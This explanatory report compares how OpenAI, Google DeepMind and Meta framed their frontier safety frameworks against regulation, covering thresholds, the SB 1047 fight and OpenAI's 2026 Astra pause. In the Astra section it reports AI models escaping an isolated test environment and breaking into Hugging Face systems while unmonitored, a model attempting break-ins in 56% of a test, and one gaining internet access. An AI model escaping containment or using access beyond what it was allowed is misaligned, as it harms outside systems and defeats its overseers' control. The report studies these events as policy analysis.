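# How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta positioned their frontier safety frameworks relative to government regulation

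## What a frontier safety framework is, and four ways it can relate to law

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. OpenAI published one in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025. No law required these frameworks when they were published. California has required large developers to have one since January 2026, and the European Union has a code of practice that calls for something similar from its signatories.

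Throughout those years the same companies were also telling governments what the law on AI should be. This raises the question of whether each company saw its own framework as a draft for legislation, a reason to do without legislation, or something else.

### How a framework works

Someone with a little technical training might ask an AI model for help making a biological weapon. A company that worries about this has to decide, before the model exists, how much help would be too much. It does this by setting a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards.

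OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what that person could have got from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found does not reach the threshold.

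OpenAI then tests whether the model can supply sensitive information, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, at five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. It also tests whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because they want to know what a determined attacker could extract, and they treat the result as a lower bound. They run automated tests first, and slower work, such as probing by experts or studies in a real laboratory, can follow. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

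If the model has reached High, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask, or give access only to people it trusts. It must also protect the model against theft. A higher threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole production of a biological threat without a human. For such a model, OpenAI also commits to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At both levels, the policy covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it excludes most everyday harms of AI.

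Google DeepMind and Meta follow the same steps but define their thresholds differently. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) called Google DeepMind's thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defined them as the minimum capabilities a model needs to play a part in causing severe harm. The company planned to run "early warning" tests often enough to give notice before a model reached a threshold. Meta (2025) started with a list of catastrophic outcomes, described scenarios that could lead to them, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. A model that gives significant help without enabling a whole scenario is "high" risk, and Meta holds it back until it has reduced the risk. If a model does enable a scenario and Meta cannot make it safe, the risk is "critical" and Meta stops development.

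The word "critical" therefore means different things in the three documents. OpenAI would rate a model that let a novice make a known biological weapon as High, and could still release it with good safeguards. Under Meta's 2025 rules, the same model could well count as critical if the safeguards failed.

Some companies' policies lack some of these elements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine have capability thresholds and eight have conditions for halting development. The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have both. But each company writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, which is why the policies' relation to law matters.

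### How the three documents came about

In July 2023 several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no public authority can enforce as such. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their new models to find dangerous abilities, including helping with biological weapons and copying themselves, and to publish reports on the results. These promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. They included no thresholds and no promise to hold a model back.

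The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the companies' commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Thresholds became part of official discussion with the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all did so, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, the government published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists nine practices. The first, "responsible capability scaling", is very nearly a frontier safety framework.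 A company that follows it sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, prepares to pause if those safeguards are not ready, and tells the authorities when a model has met a threshold. The government mandated none of the practices and told readers not to take the paper as "government policy that must be enacted".

Anthropic, a rival developer, had already released a similar framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic says the policy was the first of its kind.

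OpenAI (2023) responded to the British request by announcing that it was working on a Preparedness Framework. It said it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can jump without an increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. OpenAI released the beta version in December and described it as "one more way" of meeting the July commitments.

Bletchley also showed how little a government can do when a company is slow to honour a voluntary commitment. Several countries and the leading developers agreed there to state-led testing of new models before release, according to the chair's statement (UK Government, 2023). By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to open up their models had yet to give the British testers that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary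 safety commitments*.

At the next summit, in Seoul, companies committed to practices that the British government had earlier listed as options. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, again including OpenAI, Google and Meta, undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit, in France. Under the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies' home governments had a modest role. They could contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate" and receive details that a company kept from the public. There was no penalty for a company that missed the deadline or published a framework with little substance.

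OpenAI's beta framework preceded the Seoul commitments by five months, and Google DeepMind's framework preceded them by four days. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* allowed for this, saying that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". Only Meta's came afterwards, on 3 February 2025, shortly before the French summit, and Meta opened it by describing it as "in line with" the Seoul commitments. Those commitments can therefore explain when Meta published its framework, but not why the other two exist. This is easy to miss because, by then, OpenAI also presented its framework as aligned with its promises at Bletchley and Seoul.

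All three companies have since revised their policies. OpenAI issued its second version in April 2025 and has been rewriting it since August 2026. Google DeepMind reached version 3.1 in April 2026, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The same month, Meta replaced its framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds the risk of losing control of a model (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, Meta, 2026).

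### Four relations to law

A framework can be a forerunner of law, a substitute for it, a supplement to it, or a document written to comply with it. These categories are this report's own. The companies do not use them, and someone else could reasonably define them differently.

A forerunner is a model for later law. For a framework to count as one, the company has to argue that the law should come to require what the framework contains, or support a bill that would do so. General praise for regulation is not enough. Anthropic's chief executive gave a clear example in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, where he said that responsible scaling policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". The White House commitments come close, since the companies meant them to last only until regulation took over. Google DeepMind's announcement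 of May 2024 is harder to classify. Dragan and colleagues hoped to agree on "standards and best practices" with others, but that hope alone does not make the framework a forerunner, because an industry can have standards for decades without any legislature adopting them.

A framework acts as a substitute for law when a company cites it, or the voluntary commitments behind it, as a reason for lawmakers to drop, delay or weaken a rule. Opposing a bill is not enough, because a company may object to the bill's cost or want one national rule instead of fifty state rules, and neither objection depends on having a framework. Companies will seldom describe their own frameworks as substitutes, so the classification usually has to rest on what they argued and when. Anthropic evidently expected that its policy might be seen this way. In its *Policy Recap Q4 2023*, it offered the policy as a prototype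 for regulation but "crucially, not as an alternative to regulation".

Calling a framework a supplement to the law is informative only when a law covers the same ground and the company publicly keeps up some practice that the law does not require. In 2023 there was hardly any law on the subject, so every part of a framework trivially went beyond it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anyone can check such a claim by comparing each practice with the statute, at least where the company has published the practice.

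A compliance document is one that a company writes, or formally puts forward, to satisfy a particular law. This relationship is the easiest of the four to establish because the company has to name the law. OpenAI released a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with the announcement just quoted. OpenAI says it is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws, which it names. The document serves as OpenAI's official framework under the Californian statute and as its public summary under the EU code.

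One framework can fit several of these categories at once. Suppose a company publishes a framework to comply with California law, includes tests that the law does not require, and urges Congress to write the whole framework into federal law. The framework is then a compliance document, a supplement and a forerunner. If the company also tells legislators in another state that the framework makes their bill unnecessary, it is a substitute too. Amodei treated prototype and substitute as opposites, and for any one law they more or less are. But a company can want a federal statute modelled on its framework and use the same framework to argue against a state bill.

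The labels can also change while the text stays the same. OpenAI introduced the Preparedness Framework as a way of keeping promises that were to last only until there was regulation, which suggests a forerunner. When California and the EU introduced regulation, OpenAI kept the framework and presented part of it as an extra.

### Text, lobbying and other people's arguments

Arguments about these documents often mix up a framework's wording, the company's advice to lawmakers, and other people's use of the framework. These three can support different conclusions.

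Google DeepMind's announcement of its framework mentions government mainly as a partner for collaboration. Three days later, the company's post *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024) offered the framework as a contribution to shared approaches to risk and urged the summits to help avoid "a patchwork of national testing and governance regimes", a view the announcement had not expressed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that OpenAI likewise put its proposals for federal law in a separate blueprint in June 2026, which would build on state laws already passed or pending. Statements made outside the framework should weigh most for the labels forerunner and substitute, because both concern laws that do not yet exist, and companies can use such statements to argue for the laws they want. For the labels supplement and compliance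 document, the wording of the framework and the law matters more.

Other people's arguments are weaker evidence of what a company meant. When Meta published its framework, *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, pointed out that the release was not entirely Meta's choice, because the company had already committed to it at Seoul, though no regulator could enforce that promise. British officials used the voluntary commitments in two different ways, neither of which shows what OpenAI, Google or Meta wanted from the law. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", which comes close to treating them as a substitute for law. According to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy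 for AI Right*, the same department was planning a bill to make the companies' existing commitments legally binding, which would have made them a forerunner of law.

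## What the three frameworks say about government and about being binding

None of the three frameworks gives a public authority the power to stop a release. Where governments appear in these documents, they test models, give advice or receive information, and the company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both changed what they offer governments between versions of their frameworks.

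### What the companies offer governments

OpenAI made its plainest offer to governments in the first version of its framework. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) includes a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases", so that outsiders can test the models in more depth. Under that version, OpenAI's leadership decided on this access and only the board could overrule it, so the company itself could decide how much access a government got.

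On 6 December 2023, twelve days before OpenAI published the beta, the head of its Preparedness team gave a written statement to a Senate AI Insight Forum, one of a series of meetings at which senators gathered advice on AI legislation. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) described the parts of the coming framework and wrote that releasing more powerful systems step by step helps society prepare for them. Although the forum was an obvious occasion to offer the framework as a model for a law, he asked for no law and did not mention regulation. He linked the framework to government only through the voluntary commitments of July 2023. The statement presents the framework as neither a forerunner of law nor a substitute for it, but this is weak evidence of OpenAI's position, since Mądry ran a technical team and the company had other people to take its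 requests to Congress.

In version 2, of April 2025, OpenAI says it decides which dangerous abilities to track using its own research and, "where appropriate", feedback from academics, industry bodies and the US government, "as well as relevant legal and policy mandates". The reference to legal mandates adds little as a promise, because OpenAI has to obey the law whether or not its framework mentions it. OpenAI goes a bit further on nuclear and radiological risks, where it plans to consult US officials about safeguards because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But the section on outside participation does not repeat the beta's offer of government access. In that section, OpenAI offers third-party testing if it decides a model needs it, and "when available and feasible".

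In Version 2, OpenAI also backs particular legislation, on a risk it was removing from the framework. The beta had covered persuasion, meaning AI-generated content strong enough to change what people believe or do. OpenAI dropped it in 2025, arguing that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for state legislation in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI content. It would still handle persuasion through its rules for users. For this risk, at least, OpenAI left part of the problem to legislators without offering its own thresholds as a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that persuasion calls for a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

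Google DeepMind's first offer was vaguer, though the company later made it more definite. Google DeepMind (2024) called the first version of its framework "exploratory" and took its basic scheme from "Responsible Capability Scaling", a term from the British government's Bletchley paper. That paper was voluntary, so borrowing from it committed the company to nothing. Google DeepMind was still exploring internal policies for alerting outsiders when a model passed an evaluation threshold, and it referred to "relevant stakeholder bodies" without naming governments.

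Version 2.0, of February 2025, does mention governments. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind (2025) aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" where this will help the development of safe AI. The information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. The company decides whether the risk is unmitigated, whether sharing would help and what to withhold as proprietary. Because it wrote "aim" rather than "will", it would not clearly break its commitment if it told nobody.

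The vocabulary had changed again by version 3.1, in April 2026. The opening of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaces "Responsible Capability Scaling" with "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks", and the "powerful capabilities" of 2024 with "high-impact capabilities". Both new phrases resemble the language of the EU AI Act and its code of practice, probably not by coincidence. A smaller change appears in the company's summary of how such frameworks work. In 2024 Google DeepMind intended to involve outside parties "where appropriate", while its current summary reads "where required or appropriate". Outside testing has since become a regular part of its reporting. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate sections on independent external tests.

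Meta addressed governments mainly through its case for open release, which lets anyone download and run a model. When Meta published its framework in February 2025, it argued that open release supports American technological leadership and national security, and that outside researchers who examine open models help find their risks. Officials considering restrictions on open models were an obvious audience. A framework helps Meta's case with them because it shows that Meta would hold some models back, but that alone does not make it a substitute for law.

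### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Under OpenAI's beta framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the decisions, and only the board can reverse them. The leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and may act without it; OpenAI specified that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI (2025) reported in its update for the Paris summit that the board committee overseeing major releases dates from May 2024.

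OpenAI's leadership can also change the rules. In the beta, any team could propose new text, with the evidence for and against it, and the leadership would decide. Even the conditions for deployment have changed. At first, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower. Version 2 has no medium level, and OpenAI can deploy a High model once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The new rule may be no weaker in practice, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

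A company that can rewrite its framework on its own is not bound by it in the way that a party to a contract is. Revising a framework is normal, though. OpenAI called version 2 of its framework a "living document", and METR counts plans for updating among the common elements of these policies. Companies also have good reason to revise, because they are still learning how to test for these abilities.

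OpenAI also controls the staff who carry out the promise. The beta framework gave the daily work to the Preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The company also loosened its wording on stopping. In 2024 it wrote that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching a critical capability level without safeguards. In 2025 it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.1 adds a section on governance. The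 newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the section thin because the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

Meta's 2025 rules for holding back high-risk models and stopping work on critical ones were more direct. But Meta rated the models itself, and it replaced the whole document fourteen months later.

### Astra and the promise to halt

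OpenAI's promise to halt development went untested for more than a year. Under version 2 of its framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet written. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

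OpenAI had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model, Astra. It paused the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and allowed the rest to continue under monitoring. It also planned to have government agencies and some safety organisations test Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

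A security incident makes it hard to tell how much of the slowdown the framework caused. Other OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal security test, had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

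On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that did not yet meet the new security standard. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI later said the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, so the Critical threshold accounts for only part of the delay.

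OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for it. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In one expert-led test, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release the model soon, with the most advanced cyber abilities going to a small group of testers first. As part of its evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra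 never did.

OpenAI arguably kept its promise. On 7 August, when Critical was only a possibility, it immediately announced stricter controls and paused whatever fell short of them. It disclosed all this itself and accepted real setbacks to its work. But "halt further development" most naturally means stopping work on the model, and some work on Astra continued while OpenAI was putting the controls in place. The wording of version 2 does not settle whether OpenAI complied, because the company only had to "specify" a standard to end the halt. It then wrote the standard, decided that its work met it and restarted the largest run three weeks after the first announcement. The promise seems to have influenced what OpenAI did, without giving anyone outside the company a way to hold it to a particular reading.

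OpenAI's beta framework included an example close to this case. In it, the Preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training until it has sufficient safeguards, and an independent auditor confirms that they work, if the company can find a qualified one. In August 2026, OpenAI based its first announcement on evaluations from "the past few days". Its 1 September post describes testing by people inside and outside the company, but no independent audit of the decision to resume.

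OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. By then it had paused its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described that pause and OpenAI's current safeguards from training to release. No successor to version 2 had appeared by early December 2026, so OpenAI has been running its most dangerous models under practices that it explains in blog posts,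 while the framework still has its April 2025 text.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The beta contains no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI added one in version 2, under the heading "Marginal risk", which here means the extra danger that one company's model adds to the danger already in the world. The exception applies if another developer releases or develops a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

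- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but might now release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This comparison overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and the new exception lowers the required safeguards without removing them. Experts disagreed about version 2, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

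The third condition is the weakest. If another developer released a model with High biological abilities and no safeguards, OpenAI could cut its own safeguards a long way and still be more protective than that developer. Only the first condition could prevent this, and it is easiest to meet in this situation because OpenAI can argue that people who want the dangerous help already have it. The third condition works much better if the only rival is a company with strong safeguards, because OpenAI must stay above that company's level.

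OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary assessment, where these conditions do not apply. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", including models from other companies. Commentators noticed this line less than the adjustment clause, but it could matter as much, because OpenAI could in principle let a competitor's release affect its judgement without announcing an adjustment.

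Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has a similar clause but does not require the company to announce its use. The framework recommends a level of security against theft for each Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind may adjust that security level if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing a model outweigh the risks. The company said its security recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them" and are otherwise of limited use to society. It recommended very strong security for a model that could automate AI research at a competitive cost, but stressed that the whole field would have to adopt it.

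Meta's threshold depends on what other models are available, since a model can hardly "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if another could enable it equally well. Read literally, this threshold means that a rival's release could lower the rating of Meta's model even if the model itself had not changed. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its own criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", but OpenAI measures this against existing tools, such as those of 2021, and excludes frontier AI. A competitor's new model therefore does not change that baseline, although it can still affect OpenAI's safeguards.

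This is an argument for common rules. If each company may relax its safeguards when another is careless, the least careful developer strongly influences everyone's safeguards. Each company can be right that its own model adds little to the danger, even though the industry as a whole makes the danger much larger than it would be if everyone held back. No company can solve this by improving its own framework, but a rule that binds all of them could, because each would know that its competitors had to bear the same burden. Google DeepMind's remark about the entire field supplies most of the premises for this argument, and OpenAI's clause is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but neither company asked for a law in its framework. OpenAI came closer in a separate 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for "government interventions that shift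 incentives".

Supporters of such clauses reply that they are sensible and realistic. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, a company that withholds it gives the public little extra protection and may deprive defenders of a tool that attackers have. An unconditional promise might also be less reliable than it looks, because a company under heavy competitive pressure could quietly drop it. OpenAI at least says in advance when it would loosen its requirements, and it has to announce that it is doing so.

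The reply is strongest for abilities that anyone can already get, and weak for a company that reaches a threshold first, since that company can't point to a rival's release. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and OpenAI did not invoke the marginal-risk clause in its August and September announcements. Someone who accepts the reply can also favour common rules, which would make the exception unnecessary among the developers they covered. A national law would reduce the number of rivals a company has to worry about, but developers in countries without such rules would still raise the problem.

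## OpenAI's case against SB 1047 and its later call for mandatory rules

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set common rules for frontier developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules that overlap substantially with those in SB 1047.

### What the bill would have required

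The final version of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as some expensive modifications of such models. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that no known model had yet used that much computing power, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models and at companies rich enough to build them.

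SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol resembled a frontier safety framework in that the developer would have written it, chosen the tests and published a copy, leaving out such things as trade secrets. But it had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, and the developer had to carry it out as written. OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model, which left room for argument in the Astra case, might well not have been specific enough.

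Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and to give that office access to the full protocol and audit report. The Attorney General could sue, and if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation.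 The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

One clause of SB 1047 could have given the companies' frameworks legal weight, whether or not the companies wanted that. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered whether its safety protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparable models. A strong protocol at one company could therefore have raised the legal standard for the others.

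### The letter of 21 August 2024

A week before the final votes, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely, and then argued against the bill:

- Frontier risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, are matters of national security.
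- Federal agencies have the expertise to manage these risks, and states competing for the same scarce experts would dilute it.
- A patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.
- Federal action is already under way.

From this Kwon concluded that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that SB 1047 should not become law.

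Wiener replied in a press release that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, and that the bill only asked large labs to do what they had already committed to do. Both claims are slightly too strong. Kwon did object to giving enforcement and compliance responsibilities to the Attorney General and a new state Board of Frontier Models, but this objection was about who would enforce the rules. He did not say that any test, audit or report would be harmful or too expensive, and he left open whether OpenAI would have accepted the same duties from Congress.

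The companies had made promises of this kind to the White House and at Seoul. According to the NZ Herald, Wiener told reporters that the chief executives of Meta, Google and OpenAI had all "volunteered to testing". They had not volunteered for yearly audits or financial penalties. The bill's threshold for harm was also far lower than OpenAI's, which is hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

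Former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that developers had "already largely agreed" to SB 1047's requirements. The main difference, they wrote, was that the bill would make developers show the public they were keeping their promises and hold them accountable if they did not.

### How well the argument holds up

Kwon's point about expertise has some merit, since much of what is known about nuclear weapons is classified and a state attorney general's office has little experience with pathogens. But SB 1047 left testing to developers and checking to auditors, and it required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Attorney General would mainly have had to show that a company had been careless, which is ordinary work for lawyers. A state also doesn't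 have to leave a risk to the federal government just because it matters to national security, unless the state's rules interfere with federal ones. The bill deferred to federal law wherever the two conflicted.

Kwon based the claim that companies would leave on a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that they might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was headquartered. A company could still have avoided the bill by withholding its models from the state, but it would have lost a very large market. Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU AI Act and had not carried it out.

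The patchwork argument is better, because two states could demand incompatible tests of the same model. In 2024, though, no other state had a comparable law on frontier safety. OpenAI was also willing to accept some state rules with national effects. That same month it supported AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content that would have been hard to comply with in California alone. Kwon's letter allowed for this by leaving deepfakes, bias in hiring and infrastructure to the states.

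The claim about federal action was the weakest. Kwon pointed to international declarations, the voluntary commitments of July 2023, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He presented the bills as examples of efforts to regulate frontier models, but as he described them, none would require a developer to hold back a dangerous model. One backed the AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third dealt with AI education.

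The executive order did require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The three bills had already lapsed when the previous Congress ended. The revocation was foreseeable when Kwon wrote. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* noted that the Republican platform, adopted the month before, promised to repeal the order.

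By August 2026 there was federal review of new models, but it was voluntary. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes five Democratic senators' complaint that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque. This undermines Kwon's suggestion that California could safely wait for a federal law, though it doesn't prove he was wrong to prefer one. Saunders and Kokotajlo had replied in 2024 that Congress could override a California law later by passing its own.

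### Whether OpenAI offered its framework as a substitute

Kwon did not mention the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had published it eight months earlier and it covered the same dangers as the bill. He cited the voluntary commitments twice. He wrote that they "reinforced our existing practices" and helped to standardise safety work across the industry, and he presented this as part of the progress that made a federal approach preferable.

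OpenAI was therefore using the commitments as a substitute for SB 1047, but they were a minor part of its case. Kwon's main argument was that the federal government should act instead of California, and it did not depend on the commitments. Because he asked for federal regulation, he was not offering them as a permanent replacement for law. The letter did not present OpenAI's framework as a substitute for legislation or a model for it, though it would have been a natural place to propose that Congress enact something similar if OpenAI had wanted that.

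Supporters of the bill doubted that any company's promises could replace a law. Wiener told legislative hearings that "we don’t know who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what profit pressures they would face. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

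Kokotajlo told the news outlet CalMatters, in an article that LAist published, that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that internal safety rules required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The case is good evidence that companies can break their own rules, but it is a weaker argument for this bill because the model, GPT-4, was probably too small for the bill to cover.

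### Google, Meta and the veto

Meta objected to the substance of the bill much more than OpenAI did. In a June 2024 letter, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that "there are no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. He also complained about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

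Only weeks earlier, at Seoul, Meta had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and assess its models against them. Sherman's position did not outright contradict that promise, because a company can sensibly experiment with a test that it would not want a court to judge it by. But Sherman used unfinished voluntary work as a reason not to legislate yet. This comes closer to treating a framework as a substitute for legislation than anything in Kwon's letter does, although Meta had no framework at the time.

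Sherman's point about open models was partly right. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open release, and the final text limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. But a developer would also have had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, which is much harder for a company that lets anyone download and alter its model than for one that keeps it on its own servers.

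Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, LAist reported. All three companies belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. TechNet and other associations argued that AI safety was already "appropriately being addressed at the federal level", Lovely reported.

Anthropic, which also had a framework, took a different course and asked for amendments. One would have let developers design their own safety plans and held them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. After the legislature adopted some of its requests, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

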